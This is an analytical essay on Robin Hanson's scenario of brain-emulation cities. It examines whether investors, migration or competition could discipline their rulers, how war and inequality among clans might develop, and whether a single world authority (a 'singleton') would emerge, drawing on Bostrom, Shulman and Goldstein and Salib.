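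A written constitution adds little if the ruler can replace its judges. For example, in October 2012 the Supreme Court of Honduras ruled against the country's first law for charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws inside an existing country. According to Cato Unbound, a second law survived review after the justices who had opposed the first one lost their seats. That change helped investors, but a government that can remove judges could do so again to break its promises.

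The threat of a takeover might work better. If a city is worth 1,000 when its ruler follows the markets and 800 when he ignores them, a buyer could pay 900 for it, replace the ruler and gain 100. Hanson points out that hostile takeovers would introduce a new form of competition between governments. But em cities would be enormous. If five equal cities held all the world's capital, half the shares in one of them would cost at least a tenth of that capital. The most likely buyer would be another city, and a successful takeover would leave only four independent cities.

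Hanson's main historical case, the British East India Company, was subject to the British Parliament, which reduced the shareholders' influence in 1773 and nationalised the company in 1858. The case shows that investors can own a government for a long time, but it provides little evidence about whether they could discipline one that answered only to them.

### Could residents leave?

Residents might discipline a ruler by moving away. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout proposed a model in which communities offer different combinations of taxes and services, and people move to the one they like best. A town that charges 10 for services that another town provides for 7 loses its residents. People have no reason to hide what the services are worth to them, because they reveal it by moving. Tiebout made seven assumptions, and most of them fit Hanson's cities badly:

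| Tiebout's assumption | Em cities |
|---|---|
| Residents can move freely | Partly true: minds travel as data but need hardware when they arrive |
| Residents know what each community offers | Mostly true: an em can send a copy to find out |
| There are many communities | False: most ems live in a few large cities |
| Residents live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they live | False for workers, but true for many retirees |
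| One community's services don't help or harm another | False: a city's army, for example, threatens its neighbours |
| Each community has a best size for the services it offers | Doubtful: ems gain from being near one another, and congestion costs them less |
| Communities below their best size try to attract residents | Doubtful: a city can copy the workers it already has |

Of the conditions for competition between cities, ems would best meet the need for information about other cities. A kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, could send a copy to another city for one calendar day and get a report on 2.7 years of life there.

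Moving between cities is hard even for ems, who can travel as data. Hanson says most ems fear mind theft, which could lead to slavery or torture, so an em has to trust the new city's computers before arriving. The old city may also keep a copy of an em who leaves. A dishonest city could restart its best engineer from that copy, so unlike a human city, it would lose very little when she left.

Jobs tie ems to a city more firmly than they tie the residents in Tiebout's model. Suppose a team earns 100 in the city where its clients work, would earn 70 in another, and would pay 5 to move. The first city can charge the team up to 35 more than the second before the team gains by leaving. Hanson recognises this danger in *Why Not Sell Cities?* on Overcoming Bias, where he imagines selling a whole city to one owner for twenty years. The owner could resolve land-use conflicts, but could also raise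 the rent of those especially attached to the place, such as a firm with an expensive plant. Slow Boring links the poor government of rich American cities to the advantages of being near other people, like those the team gets from being near its clients.

A rival city could reduce this advantage by holding a combinatorial auction, in which a thousand teams could bid for space on the condition that they all win it. If their clients joined the bid, each team would keep most of its 100, losing only the cost of the move. The old city would have a strong reason to prevent such a bid, perhaps by inspecting large data transfers.

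A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, can't trap its residents because a national government above it protects their freedom to move. The reader expected a corporate state with no government above it to restrict migration, as many countries have done. This is a serious objection to relying on residents' freedom to leave in Hanson's scenario, where each city governs itself.

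Retirees come closest to Tiebout's residents because they could choose a city for its laws and taxes. They live on savings, and at human speed they could join virtual meetings from another continent. But a ruler who depends on workers might not care much whether retirees stayed.

Investors have a better chance of restraining a ruler than workers do. *The City in the Future of Federalism* describes an older theory of federalism in which the threat of capital flight sharply limits what local governments can do. The 2022 chapter criticises the theory for presuming that cities are weak. American states have helped make that true by taking power away from cities.

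Em hardware mostly stays where it is, but investors can build new hardware elsewhere. Suppose five cities have 100 units of capital each, and investors boycott one of them for three months because of its bad ruler, while the world's capital keeps doubling every month. The boycotted city's share falls from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent. That is fast by human standards, but three months last about 250 years for a kilo-em, so most of the workers who suffered under the ruler would retire before the boycott had its full effect.

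Better government could also weaken competition. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that if futarchy works as well as he hopes, organisations should grow larger and face fewer rivals. A city that adopted decision markets to compete with other cities might therefore grow until competition no longer forced it to follow those markets.

### Fewer and larger wars

Hanson expects big cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. He writes that wars today, like cities, are distributed evenly across all possible sizes (quoted in Alexander 2016, *Book Review*). If the smallest state is a city of billions, most of the small sizes of war disappear.

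Having fewer, larger cities could reduce war overall because there would be fewer pairs of possible opponents. With n cities there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for fifty cities and 10 for five. If every pair is equally likely to fight, and that likelihood stays the same when fifty cities become five, wars become about 120 times rarer. Each war between two equal cities then involves 40 per cent of the world instead of 4 per cent, so the average share of the world at war falls by a factor of about 12. However, the chance of war for each pair might rise if every city had only four rivals to watch.

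Historical evidence is mixed on whether states fight more when they differ more in size. Adamson and Koyama found more violence between Greek city-states that differed more in size, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Non-Roman violence in the Mediterranean declined as Rome took over. Across other empires, however, they found more battles when a few empires were much larger than the rest. In *Big War Remains Possible*, Hanson finds the theoretical arguments for a decline of war inadequate.

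Hanson thinks ems might be more prone to war than humans because they are poorer, but less prone because they are older. An em with a distant backup need not fear death, although its clan would still fear the destruction of its hardware.

Competition can waste a lot even without fighting. Skaperdas (2011) studied states whose rulers own them and try to maximise tax revenue minus the cost of governing. He argues that competition among such rulers is more stable than self-government, but that the rulers spend all the savings from public security on contests for power. In a simple model of such a contest, each city's chance of winning equals its share of total military spending. If n equal cities compete for a prize worth V, they spend a total of V(n − 1)/n, or 80 per cent of the prize when there are five cities.

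### Profit, influence and weaker neighbours

A city's outcome measure affects how it treats a neighbour that can't defend itself. Suppose city A has 400 units of wealth, its weak neighbour B has 100, and the remaining cities have 500. A city governed for profit tries to increase its own 400. A city governed for long-term influence might try to increase its 40 per cent share of the total instead. Their decision markets would give different advice:

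| A's choice | A's wealth | A's share | For profit | For influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trade deal that gives A 5 and B 20 | 405 | 39.5% | Accept | Refuse |
| A raid that costs A 60, captures 70 and destroys B's other 30 | 410 | 45.1% | Attack | Attack |
| An attack that costs A 20 and destroys everything B has | 380 | 43.2% | Refrain | Attack |

A for-profit city is willing to fight, but only when it can take more than the war costs. Hardware may be difficult to capture at a profit because it is hot, fragile and dependent on working cooling pipes. Trained minds would be easier to steal, since a raider only has to copy them.

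The city that seeks influence may attack even if it captures nothing. If its share of all wealth is s and it destroys d units of other cities' wealth, it gains share whenever its own loss is less than:

d × s/(1 − s)

A city with 10 per cent of the world's wealth would accept a loss of up to 11 units to destroy 100. With 40 per cent it would accept up to 67, and with half it would accept any loss smaller than the damage it caused. The measure therefore becomes more dangerous as the city grows.

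Other cities limit this danger to some extent. When A destroys B at a cost of 20, the bystanders' share rises from 50 to 56.8 per cent, a bigger gain than A's, and they bear none of the cost. A city that seeks influence would therefore rather let another city do the fighting, and it might even defend a weak neighbour to stop a rival from capturing it. A longer-term measure of influence could also include the trading partners and allies that A would lose by attacking B.

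Investors could restrain a for-profit city by owning shares in its neighbours. The raid in the table earns A's owners 10, but if they also own 40 per cent of B, they lose 40 there and would vote against it. Hanson recommends diversified portfolios to protect people facing the em transition, and widespread diversification would make such raids less likely. It would also weaken the competition that is supposed to protect residents, because investors who own both cities gain nothing when one cuts its rents to attract tenants from the other.

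## Whether one authority would come to rule all the cities

If the same investors owned every city, the cities could keep separate rulers and guards and still serve one set of owners. A fully unified world would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

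### What counts as a singleton

The term "singleton" covers more than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a machine that nobody can thwart. Even a moral code might qualify if it required its followers to favour one another, spread until everyone found it worth obeying, and was detailed enough to steer the whole society towards common goals. The members of a singleton can still want very different things. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if an independent space colony lay within reach.

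Em cities could share rules and even enforcement without forming a singleton. Suppose five of them cool their hardware with water from the same ocean and agree on how much each may warm it. Each city still decides for itself whether to keep this shared rule. If they also agree that the other four will stop trading with any city that breaks the limit, they share enforcement too, but changing the limit still requires every city's consent. They would form a singleton only if one body could set new limits, tax the cities, redraw their boundaries, and defeat any city that tried to leave.

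Real arrangements can fall between these cases. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate force. He is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under that definition between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation. It could likewise be unclear for a long time whether em cities were one state or many.

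### One decision market for separate cities

Suppose the five cities keep their own rulers but send every dispute between them to one decision market, which forecasts their total wealth. City A wants to build across a cold current that the others use. The market forecasts that a ban would cost A 30 units and gain the others 40, so the agreed procedure requires a ban.

Bostrom's definition requires the power to make A comply, so it could apply even though no official chose the ban. If the others can punish A only by cutting off trade, A does better to build anyway when that trade is worth 25 to it, but obeys when it is worth 35. The market itself has no power to make A comply, just as it would have had none in Genoa. The others could also avoid the confrontation by paying A 35 out of their gain of 40, which would leave everyone better off with the ban.

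As long as the market handles only the ocean, and a city can leave without too much harm to itself, the arrangement is a treaty with an unusual way of settling disputes. It becomes a singleton, a single authority over all the cities, if the market also decides taxes and territory and the cities reliably act together against any city that refuses to comply. The change could be gradual, since cities would naturally bring new disputes to a market that had settled a hundred well. After such a change, the people who can redefine the outcome measure might be the most powerful in the world.

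A single measure does have one clear advantage. In the earlier example of a raid on a weak neighbour, the attacker's own market approved the raid whether it measured profit or influence. A world market would have rejected it, because the raid cut the cities' combined wealth from 1,000 to 910.

Hanson's 2017 essay *Decision markets for global governance* considers using decision markets to govern the whole world. His main paper on futarchy considers thirty-three design issues, but he wrote it with a nation in mind, and at least two more issues arise at the global scale.

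A city's value can be measured relative to the rest of the em economy, which removes the effect of any boom or slump that affects everybody. A decision market for the whole world has no such comparison, so it is more exposed to decision selection bias, where a policy looks good because rulers tend to adopt it in good times.

The other concerns disasters. Suppose a policy would raise the world's wealth from 100 to 101 but has a 2 per cent chance of destroying every city. Its expected result is about 99, so the cities should reject it. But a trader who foresees the disaster can't profit from being right, because nobody will be left to pay her and her credits will be worthless. She cares only about the cases where the cities survive, so the price will be about 101 and the market will approve the policy.

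### Does better information make one organisation best?

The case for expecting a single authority rests on several premises, the first of which is that better information makes large organisations easier to run. Hanson accepts that good decision markets should let organisations grow and leave them with fewer rivals. According to *Variations*, the typical sizes of firms, clans and cities also grow with the em population and economy. That growth alone wouldn't reduce their number, because a city in an economy that doubles every month must double as fast to keep its share.

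A fall in the cost of management would matter more. In a simple model, the value of a city to each resident is:

v = g ln n − cn

Here n is the city's size as a percentage of the world, g is the strength of the gain from having more people nearby, and c is the cost of coordinating them. The value is highest when n = g/c. With g = 20 and c = 1, the best size is 20, so the world has room for five cities. If better forecasts halve c, the best size rises to 40. A single city of size 100 becomes best only when c has fallen by 80 per cent. Better information can therefore reduce five cities to two or three quite easily, but reducing them to one is much harder.

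In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that even a single organisation would need markets. They accept that computers can combine far more data than twentieth-century planners could, but argue that much economic knowledge is tacit and comes out only when people choose between real goods at real prices. This is a good argument against central planning but a weaker one against central government, since a single organisation could let clans trade freely and tax them all.

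### When a few clans own most of the capital

The second premise is that the top clans slowly pull ahead. *Variations* gives three causes: engineers find more tweaks, employers learn which clans do which jobs best, and some clans happen to do well with their capital. Hanson explains in *Boost For Being Best* that an em who is the best in the world at a job can also earn an extra wage equal to its lead over the second best. If its work is worth 1.05 credits an hour and its closest rival's is worth 1.00, it can charge up to 0.05 more and keep the job. A clan that invests this extra wage will grow faster than the rest.

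The effective number of clans shows how far this has gone. The same quantity measured the accuracy of market prices when some traders were much richer than others:

effective number = 1 / Σwᵢ²

Here wᵢ is clan i's share of all capital. For a thousand equal clans the answer is 1,000. If ten clans hold 8 per cent each and the other 990 split the remaining 20 per cent equally, it is:

1 / (10 × 0.08² + 990 × (0.20/990)²) ≈ 16

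The city still has a thousand clans, but its capital is about as concentrated as if it had sixteen equal ones. Alliances reduce that equivalent number further, to about 3 if the ten large clans form two blocs of five and to about 1.6 if all ten act together.

How long would this take? Luck works slowly. If each clan's capital moves up or down at random by about 20 per cent a month relative to the average, a thousand equal clans become the equivalent of about 380 after two years. (The general formula is roughly N × exp(−σ²T), where N is the number of clans, σ is the monthly variation and T is the number of months.)

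A lasting advantage concentrates capital faster, but still slowly. A clan that starts with 0.1 per cent of all capital and gains 5 per cent on the others every month has only about 0.3 per cent after two years. To own half of all capital by then, it would have to gain about a third on the others every month. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so it may end before a slow trend lets any one clan dominate.

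An alliance of clans would need much less time, and clans span cities. Suppose the ten large clans have the same shares of the hardware in all five cities, and votes are proportional to hardware. Any seven of them then have 56 per cent of the votes in every city. They could give every city the same policy without conquering or merging any, and if the alliance held together, it would probably meet Bostrom's definition. As with any majority, a better offer could draw some members away, but a single agreement on how to share the gains would now settle the politics of the whole world.

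Goldstein and Salib are less worried about concentration. They point out that Marx wrongly expected early owners of capital to keep pulling ahead. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who hoards something encourages others to invent a substitute. Neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its industry today, and democracies can break up firms that grow too strong, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But the United States could do that because its government had authority over the company, and no government would have authority over ten clans that controlled every city.

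A city could also pull ahead much faster than a clan. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world's output to about 15 per cent, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. If one of five equal em cities found a way to double every two weeks while the others still doubled every month, its share would rise from 20 to 89 per cent in five months. But its rivals would have a long time to respond, because five months is about 400 years for a kilo-em. The lead would last only if the city kept its method secret that long, or if the method depended on something the others couldn't copy.

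### Who would enforce a limit on copying?

Em wages stay low because anyone willing to copy may do so. Suppose four of the five cities limit copying to raise wages, and their economies then double only every two months, while the fifth city refuses and keeps doubling every month. After eight months the fifth city's share of the world economy has grown from 20 to 80 per cent, so a limit that leaves out even one city soon covers very little of that economy.

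A limit on copying would also create a new reason for crime. Hanson's post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* begins with the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom, that enslaving a worker is profitable only if free workers earn well above the cost of keeping a worker alive. At ordinary em wages, someone who runs a stolen copy saves almost nothing. If the limit raises the wage from 1 credit an hour to 2, while hardware still costs 1, each stolen copy earns whoever runs it 1 credit an hour. A million stolen copies could work unseen in what looks like an ordinary computing centre, so inspectors would have to check what every computer is running.

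In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, members tried to design a system that would need less policing. One proposed treating all the copies of a person as a single "citizen unit", much like one of Hanson's clans. Each unit would have fixed votes and a basic income and would have to support its own members, so a unit that made too many copies would make only itself poorer.

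A critic replied that units which spent everything on work and competition might take resources from the others by force, hacking or political influence. The proposer had assumed that a monopoly of power would prevent this, and the critic answered that such a monopoly was again a singleton. Another reader asked when a copy becomes different enough to deserve the right to leave its unit. The proposer suggested a yearly quota for departures, tied to economic growth. The quota would control the number of units, but somebody would have to set it and choose which applicants could leave.

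Perhaps rival cities could share the policing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes inspection teams made up of copies from each side:

- The team runs inside open-source software that protects its members from tampering.
- All the members see the same evidence, and any one of them can raise the alarm.
- Their messages are short and public, so that nobody can send out secrets in code.
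- The software regularly returns the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they have seen.

Two cities could then admit each other's inspectors without revealing their defences. The method resembles Hanson's safes, but it works continuously and covers a whole territory. Shulman suggests a government could have one watcher for every resident. If watchers ran at the same speed as the residents they watched, they would use half the hardware that runs ems. One watcher for every hundred residents would use about 1 per cent, though an illegal copy would be much more likely to escape notice.

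Joint inspection needs no central ruler, although Shulman thinks ems could extend it until it produced a singleton. Inspectors who look for illegal copies could easily look for illegal meetings too, so it matters who can change their instructions. The system remains a treaty if every city must agree to a change, but if a majority can decide, it can turn the inspectors on the minority. The essay *Singleton* lists many dangers that a world government could reduce, including nuclear war and pandemics, but warns that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk, one that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

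### The power to measure and pay

The world decision market would also need an office to measure the result and pay the traders. A clan could try to corrupt this office, as it could in a single city, but the victims would have no outside court or rival city to turn to.

The office would have power even if it never reported a false number. Capital doubles every month, so a month's delay halves the real value of a payment in credits. An official who audits one clan's winnings for a month, and pays its rivals at once, has in effect fined that clan half its winnings. Someone also has to decide what counts as wealth. If an idle computer counts at its purchase price, the market will favour policies that fill the cities with idle computers.

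Some of this is easy to prevent. Traders could keep their stakes in a fund that grows with the economy, so that delay costs them less. Each city could also run its own payment office, and the market could use the median of five measurements, which would make the system much harder for one clan to capture. But a city whose residents had lost a very large bet might then tell its office not to pay, and the other cities would again have to threaten its trade. A stronger central office would make this less frequent, but it would also be a more tempting target for capture.

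### Why the cities might stay separate

Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that did arise might later break up. Bostrom, by contrast, sees a long trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and thinks that a singleton is more likely than not in the end. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* finds evidence for both views. In its account, the Dutch, the British and the Americans led the modern state system in turn, each larger relative to the whole system than the last, but none turned the leading states into a single empire.

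The economists Levine and Modica theorize that one state dominates less of the time when outside powers have more influence. England, an outside power with about 8 per cent of continental Europe's population, repeatedly helped the weaker side there. Mongolia had less than half a per cent of China's population, and China was united more often than Europe. A world of em cities would have no outside power, at least until ems settled in space. If the theory is right, we could infer little from Europe's long history of separate states about how long the cities would stay independent.

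Distance may help cities stay independent. A message can travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about 0.13 seconds, or a little over two minutes for a kilo-em, so a world ruler could send orders much faster than a Roman emperor could. But a five-hour flight to another city would take soldiers about seven subjective months, giving the defenders plenty of time to prepare unless the ruler already had hardware there that could run his own copies. Missiles would arrive in about three subjective weeks, so destroying a rival city would be easier than occupying it.

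Assadi thinks strong defence is one of the conditions that could let local authorities ignore pressure from competitors. Defence would work best for a city that has its own power and cooling. If a city buys either from its rivals, they can defeat it without invading by cutting off the supply.

Investors also have a reason to keep the cities apart, even if they own shares in all of them. Suppose each ruler has a 5 per cent chance of seizing everything under his control. Investors then expect to lose 5 per cent of their property whether there are five independent rulers or one, but the chance of losing all of it is about three in ten million with five rulers and 5 per cent with one. If only one of the five seizes their property, the other four can help them recover. Investors might still want a merger, since a single owner of all the cities could charge higher rents, but they would need to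 trust its manager far more than they trust anyone now.

The cities may not need a ruler to solve the problems they do share. Assadi describes the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place, and each then moved along by one place a day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. No outside power had to enforce the rules, because a fisher who took the wrong place would meet the person whose turn it was, who had good reason to object.

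Em cities could share cold ocean currents in much the same way, since a city that takes too much cold water leaves its neighbour's computers hotter. Stolen copies are harder to police because they involve no visible trespass, and only the thief and the victims know about them. Coordination without a ruler therefore looks promising for heat, vibration and territory, but much less promising for limits on copying.

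Goldstein and Salib imagine a large civilisation with many levels of government, in which the broader levels impose weaker requirements. They note that most harms, such as car crashes, are local, so few problems need a worldwide authority. They also doubt that many independent groups would agree to create a permanent dominant institution when they can already bind one another with contracts, elections and laws. Their forecast is more plausible for societies that start out liberal. A few for-profit cities, run by investors and a thousand clans, might lack the elections and divided powers that are supposed to prevent such an agreement.

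Shulman and Hanson disagree about how far the drawbacks of large organisations would limit the size of a group of copies. Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could run fresh copies of its best worker at peak alertness, delete the failures from its training experiments, and rely on its members without contracts. It could also destroy a rival in a surprise attack, lose 90 per cent of its members to retaliation, and recover by copying the survivors. Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution has produced strong loyalty within bodies, teams and firms, but much less within species and nations. A group that keeps returning its members to one version also gives up innovation, because copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge. He thinks property,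 contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains, especially since ems can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone copies them. He concludes that em organisations will be at most somewhat larger than ours. He seems right about size, since perfect loyalty among copies of John doesn't make them agree with copies of Mary. But he says little about the surprise attack, which a group could launch without being the most productive in the world.

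### What competition might destroy

If the cities stay separate, they will keep competing, and Bostrom thinks that could be a disaster. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which uploaded minds contract out their thinking to specialised modules until nobody in an advanced economy is conscious. In another scenario the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, art and games disappear because they don't help anyone compete. Bostrom doesn't predict either result, but he argues that past progress gives little assurance against them, partly because we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had gone well so far.

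The first scenario requires engineers who can take minds apart and connect the pieces, which Hanson's engineers can't do. The second is closer to life in an em city. Suppose half of all capital belongs to clans that give their members some leisure, and the other half belongs to clans that don't and therefore gain 10 per cent on them every month. After two years the clans with leisure own about 9 per cent. They may be no poorer than before, but Bostrom would still regard this as a great loss, because the other clans now hold resources that could have supported better lives.

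Bostrom's remedy is to tax the way of life that competition favours and subsidise the one worth keeping, which wastes less than a ban. A tax that cancelled the 10 per cent advantage would keep the two groups' shares steady. But a city that introduced the tax alone would fall behind the others, and might never introduce it if it foresaw this. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in this way.

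Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that the clans with leisure could protect it with their own money. More productive rivals might rob them or get governments to pass laws against their interests. Their descendants might come to want different things. And if everyone would like a world with some joy in it, each clan can leave others to pay for preserving it.

Assadi thinks strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence, might also stop competition from deciding the future. He suggests multiplying the chances that each condition fails. For example, if the chance of a world government is 30 per cent, the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government is 40 per cent, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither is 20 per cent, then the chance that competition decides the future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34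 per cent, provided nothing else can stop it. These numbers are invented, but a person would have to be very confident about at least one of the conditions, or fairly confident about all three, to get a result below 5 per cent.

Hanson questions whether the result would be so bad. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares people who reject the em future to parents who disown their children. He notes that foragers often condemned the ways of the farmers who came after them, and that farmers condemned those of industry. He asks critics to find out what their descendants would enjoy and take pride in before rejecting them, though he accepts that some people might look closely and still reject that future. This is a fair reply to somebody who merely finds em life strange, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's first scenario, in which nobody would be there to enjoy anything.

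He also allows for some leisure. The premium for being the best at a job could pay for free time as well as investment. With a lead of 5 per cent, an em could take nearly half an hour off in a ten-hour day and still cost its employer no more than its closest rival. But a clan that uses its lead for leisure will grow more slowly than one that invests it, and this is the process that worries Bostrom.

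A singleton could fail much more completely than a city. Bostrom notes that when a single state adopts a ruinous policy, other states overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign inventions reach it, and the success of its neighbours encourages reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, which might last forever with good enough surveillance.

Goldstein and Salib make a similar point with an example in which a small group with good morals could seize power and bring about a future worth 50 per cent of the best possible one, but has only a 20 per cent chance of success. Liberal institutions would bring about a future worth 45 per cent for certain, while the takeover is worth only 10 per cent on average. They chose these numbers to make the point, and a takeover would look better if liberal institutions were likely to end in one of Bostrom's scenarios. They argue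 more generally that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and be able to remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best.

That argument holds only if nobody can manufacture voters. For artificial minds that can copy themselves, Goldstein and Salib suggest constitutional rules that might cap their total share of the vote, limit their reproduction, or require random differences in the political views of copies. The first rule would give control of an em city to its few biological humans. The last is probably impossible in Hanson's scenario, because nobody understands brains well enough to adjust their political views. That leaves a limit on copying, which inspectors would have to enforce.

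Bostrom says that a singleton could be so modest that its inhabitants would hardly notice it. But even to collect a single world tax on clans that allow no leisure, the tax office would have to know how long every copy works and rests, and a clan could hide its hardest-working copies in any computer in the world.
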